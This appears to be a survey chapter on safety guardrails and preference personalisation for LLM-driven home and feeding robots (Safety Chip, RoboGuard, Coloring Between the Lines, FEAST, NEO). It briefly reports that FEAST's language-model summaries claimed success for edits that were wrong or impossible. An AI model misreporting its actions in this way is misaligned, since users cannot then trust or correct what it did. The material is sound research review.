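Safety Chip translates a rule into a temporal logic formula in three steps. First, GPT-4 picks out the phrases that refer to objects or places, and the software matches each one to the most similar name on the robot's list of known objects and places. GPT-4 then translates the rule with letters in place of the names, as in "don't pick up A before putting B in C". Finally, the software puts the names back. An expert in temporal logic checks the formula, which is easier than writing one from scratch.

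The software joins all the formulas into one with "and", then converts it into an automaton, a set of states that records what matters about the robot's actions so far. For instance, the rule "if you open the fridge, close it later" needs two states, one for when the robot still has to close the fridge and one for when it doesn't. The robot can pass through the first state but can't finish there. Breaking a "never" rule puts the robot in a state it can't leave.

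Before the robot carries out a skill, the software checks whether the robot could still satisfy every rule afterwards. If not, the software removes the skill from the plan. A language model explains which rule the skill would have broken, and the planner tries again with this explanation in its prompt. Without the explanation, the planner would probably suggest something similar. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into such checks, and can modify an action as well as block it.

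In one example, a robot had to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. The planner tried to pick up the book, but one rule required the robot to turn on the coffee machine first, so Safety Chip blocked the skill and the planner sent the robot to the coffee machine. After the robot delivered the book, the planner tried to stop, but other rules still required the robot to put the mail on the office table and visit the television. Few people would want such rules at home, so the example tests whether a robot can follow arbitrary instructions, but not whether Safety Chip can express what users want to forbid.

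### How often the robot broke a rule

Yang and colleagues first tested Safety Chip on 20 simulated household tasks, with one to five rules each. In one set of tests, the rules covered only the order and number of visits to rooms, and in the other they also covered objects. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot completed the task and the percentage in which it broke no rules.

| Planner | Rooms: completed | Rooms: no violation | Objects: completed | Objects: no violation |
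|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the rules | 90 | 38 | 94 | 30 |
| Rules in the prompt | 100 | 56 | 100 | 56 |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100 | 54 | 96 | 62 |
| Safety Chip, translations unchecked | 76 | 84 | 88 | 94 |
| Safety Chip, translations checked | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

The planner often broke the rules when they were in its prompt, and rewording them made little difference, so vague wording doesn't explain the violations. The unchecked translations also lowered task completion, because a wrong formula can block a step the task needs.

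The perfect scores are partly a result of the design, because Safety Chip enforced the same formulas that defined a violation and the simulator gave it the true position and state of every object. The robot still completed 98 percent of the tasks, which is more informative. Current models would probably follow rules in a prompt better than the 2023 version of GPT-4 did, but a prompt still can't guarantee that they will.

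In the second test, a real Spot robot was given two tasks, each with up to ten rules, in a space with 23 objects and landmarks. Safety Chip completed 98 percent of the runs without breaking a rule. The planner with the rules in its prompt also completed 98 percent, but it followed all the rules in only 34 percent of runs, and in none with more than five rules. Code as Policies completed 53 percent and followed the rules in 55 percent.

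In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. Safety Chip stopped without breaking a rule, while both baselines went ahead. All the tests on the real robot assumed correct translations and no mechanical failures, so they show only that the plans followed the rules.

### When the formula is wrong

Newer models still make translation mistakes. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 sentences from software documents. GPT-5.2 did best, with 83 percent of its formulas correct, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 75 percent. The most common mistake was leaving out part of the sentence.

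The hardest sentence had an exception, and on average the models translated it correctly only 17 percent of the time. A household equivalent would be "You can use the balcony door except when the cat is in the room". The models' typical formula would be "always, if the cat is not in the room, the robot may use the door". This doesn't restrict the robot when the cat is in the room, though it looks right. The correct formula is "always, if the cat is in the room, the robot does not use the door".

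"Unless" causes similar trouble. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o treated "unless" as "not" when it meant "until", and translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly. A formula can also have the right structure but refer to the wrong object. In a home with two drawers, for example, a rule about "the drawer" could protect the wrong one. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) tested the whole process, including matching words to objects in the scene. The best system got between 46 and 60 percent right, depending on the setting, and matching was the main weakness.

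Most households don't have a temporal logic expert to catch these errors. Newcomb and Ochoa asked the models to explain each formula in ordinary language, and they recommend a tool that draws formulas as timelines. Users might find it easier still to judge specific cases, such as "The stove was off this morning but it's on now. May I pick up the pan?" The answer would show which of the two formulas the user meant.

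A correct formula also needs correct information about the world. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, point out that Safety Chip assumes this information is correct. They describe a robot that wipes up paint and is interrupted while rinsing the cloth. If its records list the cloth as clean, it could follow every rule and still wipe paint onto a chair. They propose keeping a restriction until the robot has evidence that it no longer applies, such as from checking the same cloth again. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) likewise warns that a formally valid plan can miss what the user meant by "safe" when its assumptions about the surroundings are wrong.

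Blocking an action can be dangerous too. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22 degrees and spilling it. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop, but the water tilted by only 5 degrees. Safety Chip checks a skill before it starts, so the robot needs other software to stop safely partway through.

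### RoboGuard: fitting general rules to a place

Safety Chip's rules name particular objects and rooms, so somebody has to write new ones for each home. RoboGuard, a system that Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, developed, starts from general rules such as "avoid hazardous areas". The robot builds a map of regions and objects and the connections between them. A language model goes through the rules one by one, works out what each means for this map, and writes formulas about the robot's own skills. If the map included a hall with a wet floor, for example, the rule could become

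always not goto(hall)

The formulas change as the map changes. For example, if the robot discovers a person, the language model can add a constraint to keep the robot from driving into them.

RoboGuard then translates the planner's plan into the same language and checks it with an automaton. It accepts the plan if the plan satisfies the formulas and otherwise replaces it with one that does. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the replacement as following the original plan as closely as possible, but their published algorithm either accepts the whole plan or falls back on the safety formulas alone. A user whose plan breaks one rule could therefore also lose the parts that were fine.

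RoboGuard proves that the final plan always satisfies its temporal logic formulas. It saves the work of writing rules for each place, but it omits the expert check that made Safety Chip reliable, so no expert reviews the formulas before they take effect. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, and temporal logic may not suit hazards that depend on how the robot moves, such as spilling a drink.

### Choosing among the safe plans

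Rules usually allow many plans, and a user may like some much more than others. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations how a user prefers a task to be done, while a fixed temporal-logic rule keeps it safe. The rule also helps the robot learn, because every behaviour that would break it counts as an example of what not to do.

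*Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a robot that learns during ordinary use. The robot's planner repeatedly solves a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of variables, the values each can take, and constraints. A constraint is a function that takes the values of one or more variables and returns true or false. A solution gives every variable a value so that all the constraints are true.

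In Coloring Between the Lines, one simulated robot fetches books for someone in bed. Its variables include which book to fetch, how to grasp it, where to stand and where to hand the book over. Engineers write fixed constraints so that the arm can reach each position and doesn't hit anything. Many combinations of book and position satisfy all of these constraints. An ordinary planner would pick any of them, while Coloring Between the Lines adds constraints about what the user likes.

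Engineers decide what kinds of preference the robot can learn, and the robot fills in the details for each user. Some learned constraints are numerical. For example, the robot learns how far a user can reach by measuring the distance from their resting hand to the handover point and finding the range of distances that work.

Other constraints are text. After the user comments on some books, GPT-4o-mini writes a summary of their taste, and this becomes part of the constraint. To judge another book, the software gives GPT-4o-mini the summary and asks how much the user would enjoy the book on a scale from 0 to 10. Silver and colleagues use this scale because the model was far too confident when it answered true or false. The software converts the probabilities of the different ratings into one probability that the user will like the book:

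p = Σ (rating/10) × (probability of that rating)

If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 7, 0.6 to 8 and 0.2 to 9, then p = 0.8. The model also lists several possible explanations of the user's taste, so that it doesn't settle on one too early.

### Trying the most uncertain safe choice

A robot that always picked what it expected the user to like could go on bringing the same kind of book forever. When it has permission to explore, the robot in Coloring Between the Lines uses active learning, which means that it chooses what to try in order to learn quickly. Among the solutions that satisfy all the fixed constraints, it picks the one with the highest average uncertainty:

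average uncertainty = (1/n) Σ H(pᵢ)

Here n is the number of learned constraints, and pᵢ is the probability that the solution satisfies constraint i. H is the same entropy that APRICOT uses to choose questions. Because the solution either satisfies a constraint or doesn't, H is highest, at 1 bit, when pᵢ is 0.5.

In Silver and colleagues' example, the user has enjoyed *1984*. The robot infers that they may also like *Fahrenheit 451*, another dystopian novel. To learn more, it brings *The Double Helix*, a scientist's memoir. The user doesn't like it or other nonfiction, so the robot infers that they wouldn't want *Cosmos* either.

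Suppose the robot gives *Fahrenheit 451* a probability of 0.8 and *The Double Helix* 0.5. It could hand over the novel at a point that the user can reach with probability 0.95, or the memoir at a point with probability 0.6. The average uncertainty is (0.72 + 0.29)/2, or about 0.50 bits, for the novel and (1 + 0.97)/2, or about 0.99 bits, for the memoir. So the robot brings the memoir and learns about both the user's taste and their reach from the result. It would never choose a point where its arm would hit the bed, however uncertain the outcome.

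One drawback of this approach is that the user sometimes gets a book the robot had reason to doubt they would like. The robot may also draw too broad a conclusion. In the main simulation, the user liked "grand, nonfictional reflections on the universe", so one bad experience with a memoir would have been a poor reason to rule out *Cosmos*. And if someone wants soup on about half of all days, soup will stay near p = 0.5. The rule treats this undecided user the same as a preference the robot has yet to learn, so the robot may keep testing soup without learning anything.

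Exploration is also safe only with respect to constraints that engineers wrote in advance. The simulated user replies "I can't reach there" when the robot offers a book too far away. A real person with a painful shoulder might try to reach it anyway, and the robot can't avoid that until it has learned their limits. For some users, somebody would have to set a cautious limit on reach before the robot started exploring.

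### Three simulations, a survey and one meal

Silver and colleagues tested their method on three simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. A cooking robot learned how much of each ingredient a user wanted and at what temperature, a cleaning robot learned which two of seven surfaces to dust, and a third robot fetched books. They mainly compared their method with a robot that ignored its learned constraints while exploring, one that always followed them, and one that switched between the two at random.

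Coloring Between the Lines learned faster and satisfied users more in all three tasks. The robot that always followed its learned constraints kept using the first book and handover position that worked. All the robots had the same fixed constraints, so the results support the exploration rule but don't show that constraints work better than, say, a summary of the user's taste in a prompt. The published graphs have no units for satisfaction, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

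A web study collected real preferences from 60 people about a robot that feeds its user, although only 13 had ever been fed as adults. For each of five meals, participants compared two sets of choices covering the dip, the positions of the plate and arm, the signal for the next bite and whether the robot should speak. One set came from Coloring Between the Lines and the other from a version with the same common sense but no information about the user. Afterwards, participants reported their own ideal choices and whether the arm would block their view.

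From the second meal on, participants preferred the personalised choices at every meal (p < 0.005). The p-value doesn't show how large the difference was. Predictions of people's choices also improved from meal to meal. Tastes varied a lot, with 29 different sequences of dip choices among the 60 participants.

The first, third and fifth meals were all some form of potato with the same two sauces, and the other two were both vegetables with the same two dips. A robot that repeated each person's last answer might have done nearly as well on dips. Participants also judged pictures and descriptions, which can't show how the choices would feel with a fork approaching their mouth.

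The only real-robot test was a demonstration with one person, who completed four meals online and then ate the fifth with the robot's help. The robot moved the plate so that its arm wouldn't block the person's view. When someone added a drink, which hadn't appeared in the earlier meals, the robot moved both the plate and the drink to keep the view clear. This shows that a learned constraint can apply to a new object, but one meal is too few to judge how reliably it does.

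### When no safe plan suits the user

Sometimes no solution satisfies both the fixed and the learned constraints. Silver and colleagues tested this by limiting the cooking robot's ingredients, so that it could always make a meal but often not the one the user wanted. The table shows the average percentages over ten runs.

| What the robot did when it couldn't satisfy the user | Meals served | Preferences met |
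|---|---|---|
| Planned again without the learned constraints | 100 | 21 |
| Gave up | 31 | 95 |
| Never used learned constraints | 100 | 0 |

The 95 percent probably refers only to the meals the robot served. If so, the robot that gave up satisfied the user in about 29 percent of all tasks, not much more than the 21 percent for the robot that planned again. The main difference is whether the user got a disappointing meal or nothing in the remaining tasks. Silver and colleagues suggest that the robot explain the problem and offer the less suitable meal, which leaves the choice to the user.

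Planning again drops all the learned constraints at once. For the book robot, these include both the user's taste and their reach, so if the shelf had no suitable books, the robot might offer an unwanted book at a point the user can't reach. It would be better to drop as few constraints as possible, which Silver and colleagues leave for future work, and to keep needs separate from tastes.

Learned preferences may also fail because the user's tastes have changed. In another test, the cooking robot recovered quickly if it discarded its old data whenever the user's tastes shifted. Discarding the data at regular intervals also worked, but less consistently. A robot that treated tastes as fixed got steadily worse.

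### Wrong limits and matters of degree

Coloring Between the Lines is only as safe as its fixed constraints. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to move a lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. A constraint against touching the pitcher wouldn't help, because the robot could pull the pitcher off the table by the cord. Engineers can't foresee every such arrangement, and a constraint that is too strict removes safe plans that the user might have preferred.

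Some wishes are also hard to express as true or false. A user may want the robot to be as quick as possible, but a constraint such as "finish within two minutes" treats 119 seconds as perfect and 121 as unacceptable. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty that grows with the time taken would suit such a wish better. With several penalties, though, somebody has to decide how to weigh them, for example how many seconds a clear view of the television is worth.

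Another approach keeps the safety limit fixed and personalises how the robot responds near it. In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026), a person steers a drone with a control that pushes back near obstacles. They can replay a flight and change how strongly the control pushed, and the software learns settings that match those changes. The method has not yet had a full user study.

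When a robot touches people, a preference can become a safety problem. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a robot whose software takes a force limit as an input, from 5 newtons (gentle enough to hold a balloon) to 15. If the robot learned the wrong limit for someone, it could hurt them. An explicit setting at least makes the limit easy to inspect and change.

### Who should decide where the safe set ends

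The robot refuses any preference outside the fixed constraints, so whoever writes those constraints decides what the user can't have. Laws and manufacturers already set some of these limits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets mandatory health and safety requirements for the design of machinery and, according to Digital Policy Alert, takes effect on 20 January 2027. It excludes some household appliances, so it may not cover every home robot.

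It also distinguishes settings the manufacturer planned from changes the manufacturer didn't foresee. An unforeseen change, including one to software, can count as a "substantial modification" if it makes the machine more dangerous and calls for new protective measures. According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must also assess machines in which self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. These rules are a practical reason to keep learned preferences separate from safety limits, as Coloring Between the Lines does. A robot that learned how hard it could safely grip someone would be harder to classify.

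Within those limits, several people may try to set rules for the same robot. Tsai and colleagues argue that a homeowner's restriction, a guest's request, a warning label and a concern generated by a language model shouldn't have equal authority. If the homeowner has closed a room to the robot, a guest's request to fetch something from it shouldn't cancel that restriction. A warning label can reveal a hazard without becoming a new rule. They propose that the robot store each protection separately from its current task, along with who set it and who may change it.

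Letting anyone add a restriction but only the owner remove one can still do harm. If one housemate bans the robot from the kitchen, another who relies on it may not get dinner. Which restrictions are appropriate also depends on the setting. RoboGuard includes respect for privacy in its standard rules but omits it for a robot that searches for disaster victims.

The hardest cases involve risks that mainly affect the user. Suppose a manufacturer limits how hot a robot can serve drinks, and a user wants hotter tea. If the robot refuses, it protects the user from a risk that adults take every day with a kettle, and the refusal matters most to someone who can't use one. But the robot might spill the tea on a child, or remember the setting and serve a guest tea that hot.

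A reasonable compromise is for the manufacturer to test a wider range than the default and let the user choose within it when only the user would bear the risk. The user should have to make this choice explicitly. A robot that saw someone drink very hot tea every day would have good evidence that they like it that way, but not that they had agreed to let the robot carry boiling water across the room.

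When the robot refuses, the user needs to know why. Safety Chip already generates an explanation of each violation for its planner. It could show the user the same explanation, along with who set the rule and whether the user can change it.

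## FEAST and VoicePilot: users adjusting a robot that feeds them

A feeding robot's mistakes can be more serious than a tidying robot's, because the user may not be able to push its arm away and a fork that moves at the wrong moment can hurt them. VoicePilot and FEAST use a language model to let people change how a robot feeds them by speaking or typing. Two people who need help with eating used FEAST at home for six meals. They eventually got most of the changes they asked for, though a researcher had to step in during every meal.

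### Why feeding is hard to personalise

Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) began *FEAST* by showing videos of a feeding robot to 21 people who need help with meals. One wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until it got close to their head. Another had a breathing tube in the windpipe and had to eat slowly. Some people can lean forward to take food off a fork, while others can't move their necks enough and need the robot to put the food inside their mouths. One participant pointed out that their abilities might change as their disease progressed, so the robot would need updating. Common sense about what most people like is little help here, because the robot can't use it to work out how far a particular person can lean.

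Meals also rarely go exactly to plan. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues list what can go wrong, drawing on the experience of a man with quadriplegia who helped design their robot. The user may cough, take only part of a bite or get drawn into a conversation. The food may fall off the fork, or a noisy room may stop the voice control from working.

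*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) studied the preferences of people with severe physical impairments for a robot's speed, distance and notifications while it fetched things for a meal. The researchers deliberately excluded feeding, and a person operated the arm remotely.

### VoicePilot: turning speech into robot code

In *VoicePilot*, Padmanabha, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2024) connected GPT-3.5 Turbo to Obi, a commercial feeding robot with four bowls and an arm with a spoon. Normally, the user presses one button to choose a bowl and another to get a scoop. With VoicePilot, the user says "Hey Obi" and makes a request, such as a large scoop of yogurt. Software transcribes the request and adds it to a prompt, and the language model writes a short Python program for the robot to run.

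The prompt has to contain:

- a description of the robot, its task and its surroundings, including which food is in which bowl, because Obi has no camera
- the movements the program can use, which are scooping from a bowl, moving to the mouth, and scraping a bowl before scooping
- instructions and examples for combining these movements, such as pausing for four seconds between bites
- rules for the code, such as using only Python and not inventing new functions
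- the settings the model can change, which are speed, acceleration and scoop depth, with their ranges and usual values
- functions that start, stop or pause the robot when the user asks

Speed and acceleration are set on a scale from 0 to 5 because the model changed them erratically when it had to use real units. The model can't control the arm's joints directly, and other software keeps the speed within a safe range.

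The user decides what to eat and when, and can change the settings or interrupt the robot by voice. The robot also announces "Scooping now" before it moves, so that the movement doesn't surprise the user (Yuan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an LLM-Based Speech Interface for Robot-Assisted Feeding*).

However, a spoken "stop" is a weak safeguard. It goes through the same transcription and language model as any other request, which took a few seconds, and someone with a mouth full of food may not be able to say it clearly. Obi's light arm and detachable spoon reduce the risk of injury, but they don't make the robot respond faster.

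### Eleven people who could feed themselves

Padmanabha and colleagues tested VoicePilot with 11 people aged 72 to 91 at an independent living facility. None had a disability, and all could feed themselves. Each watched an instructional video, tried five set tasks and then had seven minutes to eat however they liked.

Participants gave VoicePilot an average of 73.0 on the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, with individual scores from 50 to 95. Most agreed strongly that they felt in control. They also agreed that they would use the robot if they couldn't eat independently, but they had to imagine that need because they didn't have it.

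Requests to adjust a movement were less reliable than these ratings suggest. Only 6 of the 11 participants got a quick scoop on the first attempt. Six had trouble with scoop size, mainly because Obi couldn't detect how much food was left. The same scoop depth brings up less food from a nearly empty bowl, so a better language model wouldn't have solved this.

Five participants asked Obi to mix foods, which wasn't one of its ready-made movements. The model managed this for two of them by scooping from one bowl after another. A limited set of movements can therefore meet some requests the designers didn't plan for, but success depended on how the request was worded.

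### How a wish becomes an edit in FEAST

FEAST uses a larger arm, mounted on a wheelchair or a stand, that can switch between a fork, a mug with a straw and a mouth wiper. Each of its skills is a behaviour tree, like the plan for the tray-cleaning robot, with settings the user can change. For picking up a bite, the settings include speed (low, medium or high), whether to ask for confirmation, and how long to wait before continuing automatically (5 to 100 seconds).

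The user types or dictates a wish on a web page, which works on a phone or tablet. FEAST then handles it in four steps:

1. GPT-4o turns the wish into a list of edits to the behaviour trees. A wish for everything to go faster, for example, changes the speed setting in several trees.
2. Ordinary software checks that the steps and settings in the list exist. If they don't, GPT-4o tries again, up to three times.
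3. The software checks that each edit is allowed. A setting can change only within its fixed range, and the user can add only three kinds of step: a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a move back to a resting position. The arm can move back only from positions the researchers have tested.
4. GPT-4o writes a short summary of which edits succeeded and which failed.

As with Safety Chip, the limits don't depend on the language model following an instruction. But the check can't detect when a permitted edit isn't the one the user wanted. In one request, the user apparently dictated "Stop" and the software transcribed it as "Top", so FEAST turned on the confirmation pages he was trying to get rid of.

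The user can also ask why the robot did something, or what it would do in another situation. GPT-4o answers using the current behaviour trees and logs of the robot's recent actions, sensor detections and safety check results. FEAST also displays explanations when something changes, if no other page is open. But a language model writes all these explanations, so they can be wrong too.

The arm has other protections that language requests can't remove. It stops after an unexpected collision, and the fork breaks away under too much force. The user also has a physical emergency stop button, which works without the language model.

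### Gestures that suit one person's body

By default, the user opens their mouth to call for a bite and nods after a drink or a wipe. If these gestures don't suit them, they can create their own. They name and describe the gesture, then record three to five examples of it and three to five of other movements. GPT-4o writes a small program to recognise the gesture from the positions of the head and face. FEAST tests the program on the recordings with different thresholds, such as how far the head has to turn, to find the most accurate one. The user can then try the gesture with the robot's arm near their face but without a fork.

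To test this, three people without disabilities made eight gestures while straps restricted their movement. Detectors with personal thresholds scored 0.90, compared with 0.63 for detectors without them, on a measure that combines missed gestures and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The gain is large, but the scores come from the same recordings that users supplied to create the detectors, so new movements could be harder to recognise.

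### Six meals in two homes

In January 2025, two of the paper's authors used FEAST in their own homes over five days. Aimee Whitneck has multiple sclerosis and can lean forward to take a bite. Benjamin Howe has a spinal cord injury, needs the food placed inside his mouth, and controls a tablet with a device that tracks a reflective dot on his nose. After a practice meal, each ate one meal alone, one in front of the television and one with a researcher. Howe's meal with the researcher was his usual lunch, a protein shake.

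The published log of the six meals lists 29 requests for changes, ten of them during Whitneck's first meal. These examples show how the requests could turn out:

| What the user wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| Whitneck: feed me as fast as possible | Only drinks and wipes became faster; a second request sped up picking up food |
| Whitneck: press a button to end a sip, but not a bite | The first request changed every tool; it took five requests to get this right |
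| Howe: stop showing confirmation pages | The first request failed, the second did the opposite and the third worked |
| Howe: hold my head still to end a wipe, but not a drink or a bite | This worked the first time, with a gesture he had just created |

The button mattered because the robot mistook Whitneck's leaning down to drink for a nod and took the mug away too soon. The summaries helped Whitneck notice that the first edit had also changed the fork and the wiper. Whitneck then asked FEAST how else a transfer could end, and eventually gave a separate instruction for each tool. The first edit covered too much, like an over-general lesson in DROC, but in FEAST the user could see and correct the error.

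A summary can also hide an error. Howe asked the robot not to dip his apple slices in ketchup, and according to the summary, apples would now get only a light dip. But FEAST had a single dipping setting for all foods, so it couldn't dip apples differently from chicken. A researcher had to explain that the apples had ketchup on them because Howe had been selecting it on the screen by mistake.

Whitneck also needed the robot to come closer than its limit of 7 centimetres from the mouth, so a researcher lowered the limit to 6. Without a researcher, the robot would not have come that close. This is a reason to let users choose within a wider tested range, at least when the limit is too strict for someone's body.

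Over six meals, the robot picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts and delivered it in 70 of 76. Researchers intervened 18 times, 15 of them because of problems with the hardware or the web page. A damaged marker on the mug's handle caused several failures, and someone often had to refresh the page because of network problems. These counts exclude two meals that ended early, one because Howe ran out of time and the other because the robot fell, possibly after a drop in voltage.

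Users could fix some failures themselves. If the robot didn't detect the bite still on the fork, it went back to the plate for more. The user could then direct the fork to an empty part of the plate, so the food stayed on it for another try.

Both users reported more control and independence with FEAST than with their caregivers. They were less satisfied with its explanations, probably because they could ask for one only from a particular page. They asked the researchers 20 questions instead.

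### Ten situations from an occupational therapist

Jenamani and colleagues also brought in an occupational therapist who hadn't helped develop FEAST. After a practice meal, the therapist invented ten situations, such as a user who can't lean far or can't open their mouth wide, and tried to adapt the robot to each. Eight of the adaptations needed only one request. The therapist rated every adaptation a full success and preferred all ten to the default settings.

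The other two situations show more about the explanations. In one, the therapist wanted the robot to bring food without waiting for an open mouth. FEAST twice reported success, but it had only removed a confirmation page. The therapist found this out by asking whether the open-mouth signal was still needed, and a third request worked.

In the other, the therapist asked for the wiper to come within 3 centimetres, and the software rejected the request. When the therapist asked how close it could come, FEAST gave 15 centimetres as the limit. But in Whitneck's first meal, it had reported setting the wiping distance to 0.07, apparently 7 centimetres. Either the researchers had changed the limit in the meantime or one of the statements was wrong, and a user would have had no easy way to tell which.

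The therapist's experience with many patients makes these situations more realistic, but judging a robot on behalf of an imagined user is different from depending on it to eat.

### How much six meals can show

During the home meals, users selected the wrong sauce and lost their connection, which simulated users seldom do. The meals also involved poor lighting and a nose tracker that stopped working. Because the users had to eat with the settings they chose, their satisfaction is better evidence of a useful change than a match with preferences that a language model generated.

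Simulation lets researchers test many more users and compare methods under the same conditions. FEAST had only two users at home. Both had worked with the researchers since 2022, so they probably found it easier to use than a newcomer would. Five days is also too short to learn whether people would keep adjusting the robot or settle for imperfect settings.

The researchers' presence matters even more, because they entered the height of the table and the position of the user's head for each new setting, and every meal needed at least one intervention. A person eating alone might not be able to finish if the web page froze. The study shows that people with severe impairments can adjust this kind of robot with help nearby, but it does not yet show that they can rely on it without help.

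It also doesn't show that a language model is the best way to make adjustments. Nanavati and colleagues' robot uses an ordinary settings page, where users can change settings such as the fork's speed and how close it comes. Six people with motor impairments each ate a meal with it in a cafeteria, office or conference room. One of them, a co-author with quadriplegia, also used it at home for ten meals over five days. Most users rated it above their caregivers for control and independence.

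Jenamani and colleagues identified 46 kinds of request in their interviews. By their own count, FEAST can handle 36 of them and Nanavati and colleagues' robot 17. But the list includes drinking and mouth wiping, which depend on having the right tools, so the gap doesn't measure what the language model adds. The settings page lets users save their settings for different places and switch between them, while FEAST's users needed a researcher to reload old settings. Whitneck suggested letting people describe where they are eating and get suitable settings to start from.

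Neither robot learns these settings from earlier choices. Silver and colleagues' constraint method, which has been tried on a feeding robot for one meal, could learn some of them that way.

### Eating with other people

The meals eaten with other people show why one set of preferences per person may not be enough. Talking can look like a request for food if the robot waits for an open mouth. Howe therefore created a gesture of holding his mouth open for five seconds. Whitneck kept the default gesture because it required opening the mouth very wide, which didn't happen in normal conversation.

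Where a companion sat also made a difference. Howe sat opposite his companion and sometimes forgot the robot was there. Whitneck's companion sat on the far side of the robot, so Whitneck asked the arm to move back after every bite. Both users turned off the robot's voice when they had company or were watching television.

Whitneck also extended the wait before the next bite to 100 seconds, but kept watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation. Whitneck planned to set a much longer wait next time, but 100 seconds was the maximum in FEAST's published range for picking up a bite. Engineers had chosen a range that was safe but didn't suit a long conversation.

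*WAFFLE* (2025) tested whether company changes how people judge the timing of bites. When participants opened their mouths to call for food, all 15 found the timing appropriate alone, but only 11 did in company. With a fixed interval between bites, 8 found it appropriate alone and 13 in company. With wearable sensors that detected chewing, the numbers were 15 and 13. The best method for one setting may therefore be a poor default for another, even for the same person.

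In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) asked six people with disabilities what they would want from a robot that feeds them in restaurants. Each described an imagined meal, such as brunch with friends or a business lunch, while an image generator illustrated it. The study didn't use a working robot, so it shows people's hopes without testing what they would like in practice.

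Most participants wanted the robot to stay in the background, warn them before it moved, and signal with a light or a beep rather than a lot of talk. Five of the six also wanted to give it spoken commands, though one of them pointed out that it would have to filter out other voices and background noise. Another wanted buttons on good days and more help when tired or sore.

Users also wanted help with the social side of a meal. The robot could pass a dish or raise a glass for a toast, but only when the user decided it should. They disagreed about how sociable it should be. One imagined a robot called Claire that joined the conversation and had pretend food on its plate, while another said a robot that seemed like a person would be irritating.

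Two participants wanted a caregiver or companion to be able to correct the robot, and one did not. A caregiver who has known the diner for years may understand an unclear request better than the robot does. But if the robot saved every correction as the diner's preference, it could learn what the caregiver finds convenient.

Several participants wanted the robot to learn their needs, such as how small to cut their food, but not to infer anything about their disabilities. That might be hard if restaurants had a robot arm at every table, as one participant suggested. The robot would need to get each diner's settings, and an instruction to place food inside the mouth reveals something about the diner's condition.

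## Home robots in 2026: what owners can set and what they cannot

FEAST's two home users had researchers on hand at every meal. People who buy a home robot need controls they can use without that help. NEO, a humanoid robot from the American company 1X, shows what such controls may look like. Owners can schedule chores, close off rooms and decide when a human operator may take over. They have much less control over how NEO does a chore, and in 2026 it's often uncertain whether a home robot can do the chore at all.

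### Whether NEO has reached its customers

1X opened pre-orders for NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to subscribe. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised in *NEO Home Robot* that the first orders would ship in 2026, mainly in the United States. At the end of April, 1X (2026) announced full-scale production at a factory in California, but the robots were going to its own laboratory and internal home testing.

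According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a later Czech report, employees received the first robots to try at home, and some American customers should get theirs before the end of the year. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, published in late September or later, also describes deliveries as company plans. Neither report confirms that a paying customer has a NEO, though a few deliveries may have happened since.

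1X also announced that it had sold its first year of production, over 10,000 robots, in five days, but these sales were reservations with a refundable $200 deposit. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) put the buyer on a waitlist without a delivery date and state that product descriptions are only general illustrations. A pre-order therefore doesn't guarantee any of the controls 1X advertises.

### Sorting the controls

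The table combines the features on the product page, 1X's *NEO*, with those that journalists have described.

| Control | What the owner decides | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Chore list and schedule | Which chores NEO does, and when | Preference |
| Memory | What to tell NEO about themselves | Preference |
| Owner's remote control | How NEO moves, using the app and a VR headset | Correction |
| Expert Mode | When a 1X employee guides NEO through an unfamiliar chore | None of the three: it gets the chore done |
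| No-go zones | Which rooms NEO must never enter | Constraint |
| Operator permission | When an employee may connect | Constraint |
| Face blurring | Whether the operator can recognise people | Constraint on the operator |
| Data sharing | Whether 1X may use data from the home to improve NEO | Constraint on the company |

The controls for preferences are the most limited. 1X advertises organising shelves as one of NEO's chores, but two owners could schedule it for the same hour and want completely different arrangements. NEO's memory might help, but Jang and colleagues' examples are birthdays, grocery lists and progress in language lessons. These are conversational uses, and they don't show that a remembered fact would change where NEO puts a jar. MEMENTO's planners often failed to act on the right fact even when it was in their prompt.

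SMARTmania reports that an operator can connect to NEO only at a time the owner has scheduled, and only after the owner lets them in by voice or through the app. Rings of light where the robot's ears would be change colour while the operator is connected. Blurring faces doesn't hide letters on the table. No-go zones also apply to NEO's own work, so if an owner closes off the bathroom to keep strangers from seeing it, NEO can't clean it.

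The owner in this case probably wants a narrower rule, such as "never enter the bathroom while an operator is connected". That is easy to write in the temporal logic that Safety Chip uses, but 1X's advertised controls don't include such conditions. 1X also sets some limits itself. For now, it has blocked NEO from cooking at all.

In Expert Mode, an employee who folds an owner's laundry by remote control will probably fold it in their own way or the company's. The session also trains the model that all NEOs share, so the robot may learn the employee's habits rather than the owner's. The product page describes expert sessions as a way for NEO to learn, but doesn't say the same of sessions in which owners control the robot themselves.

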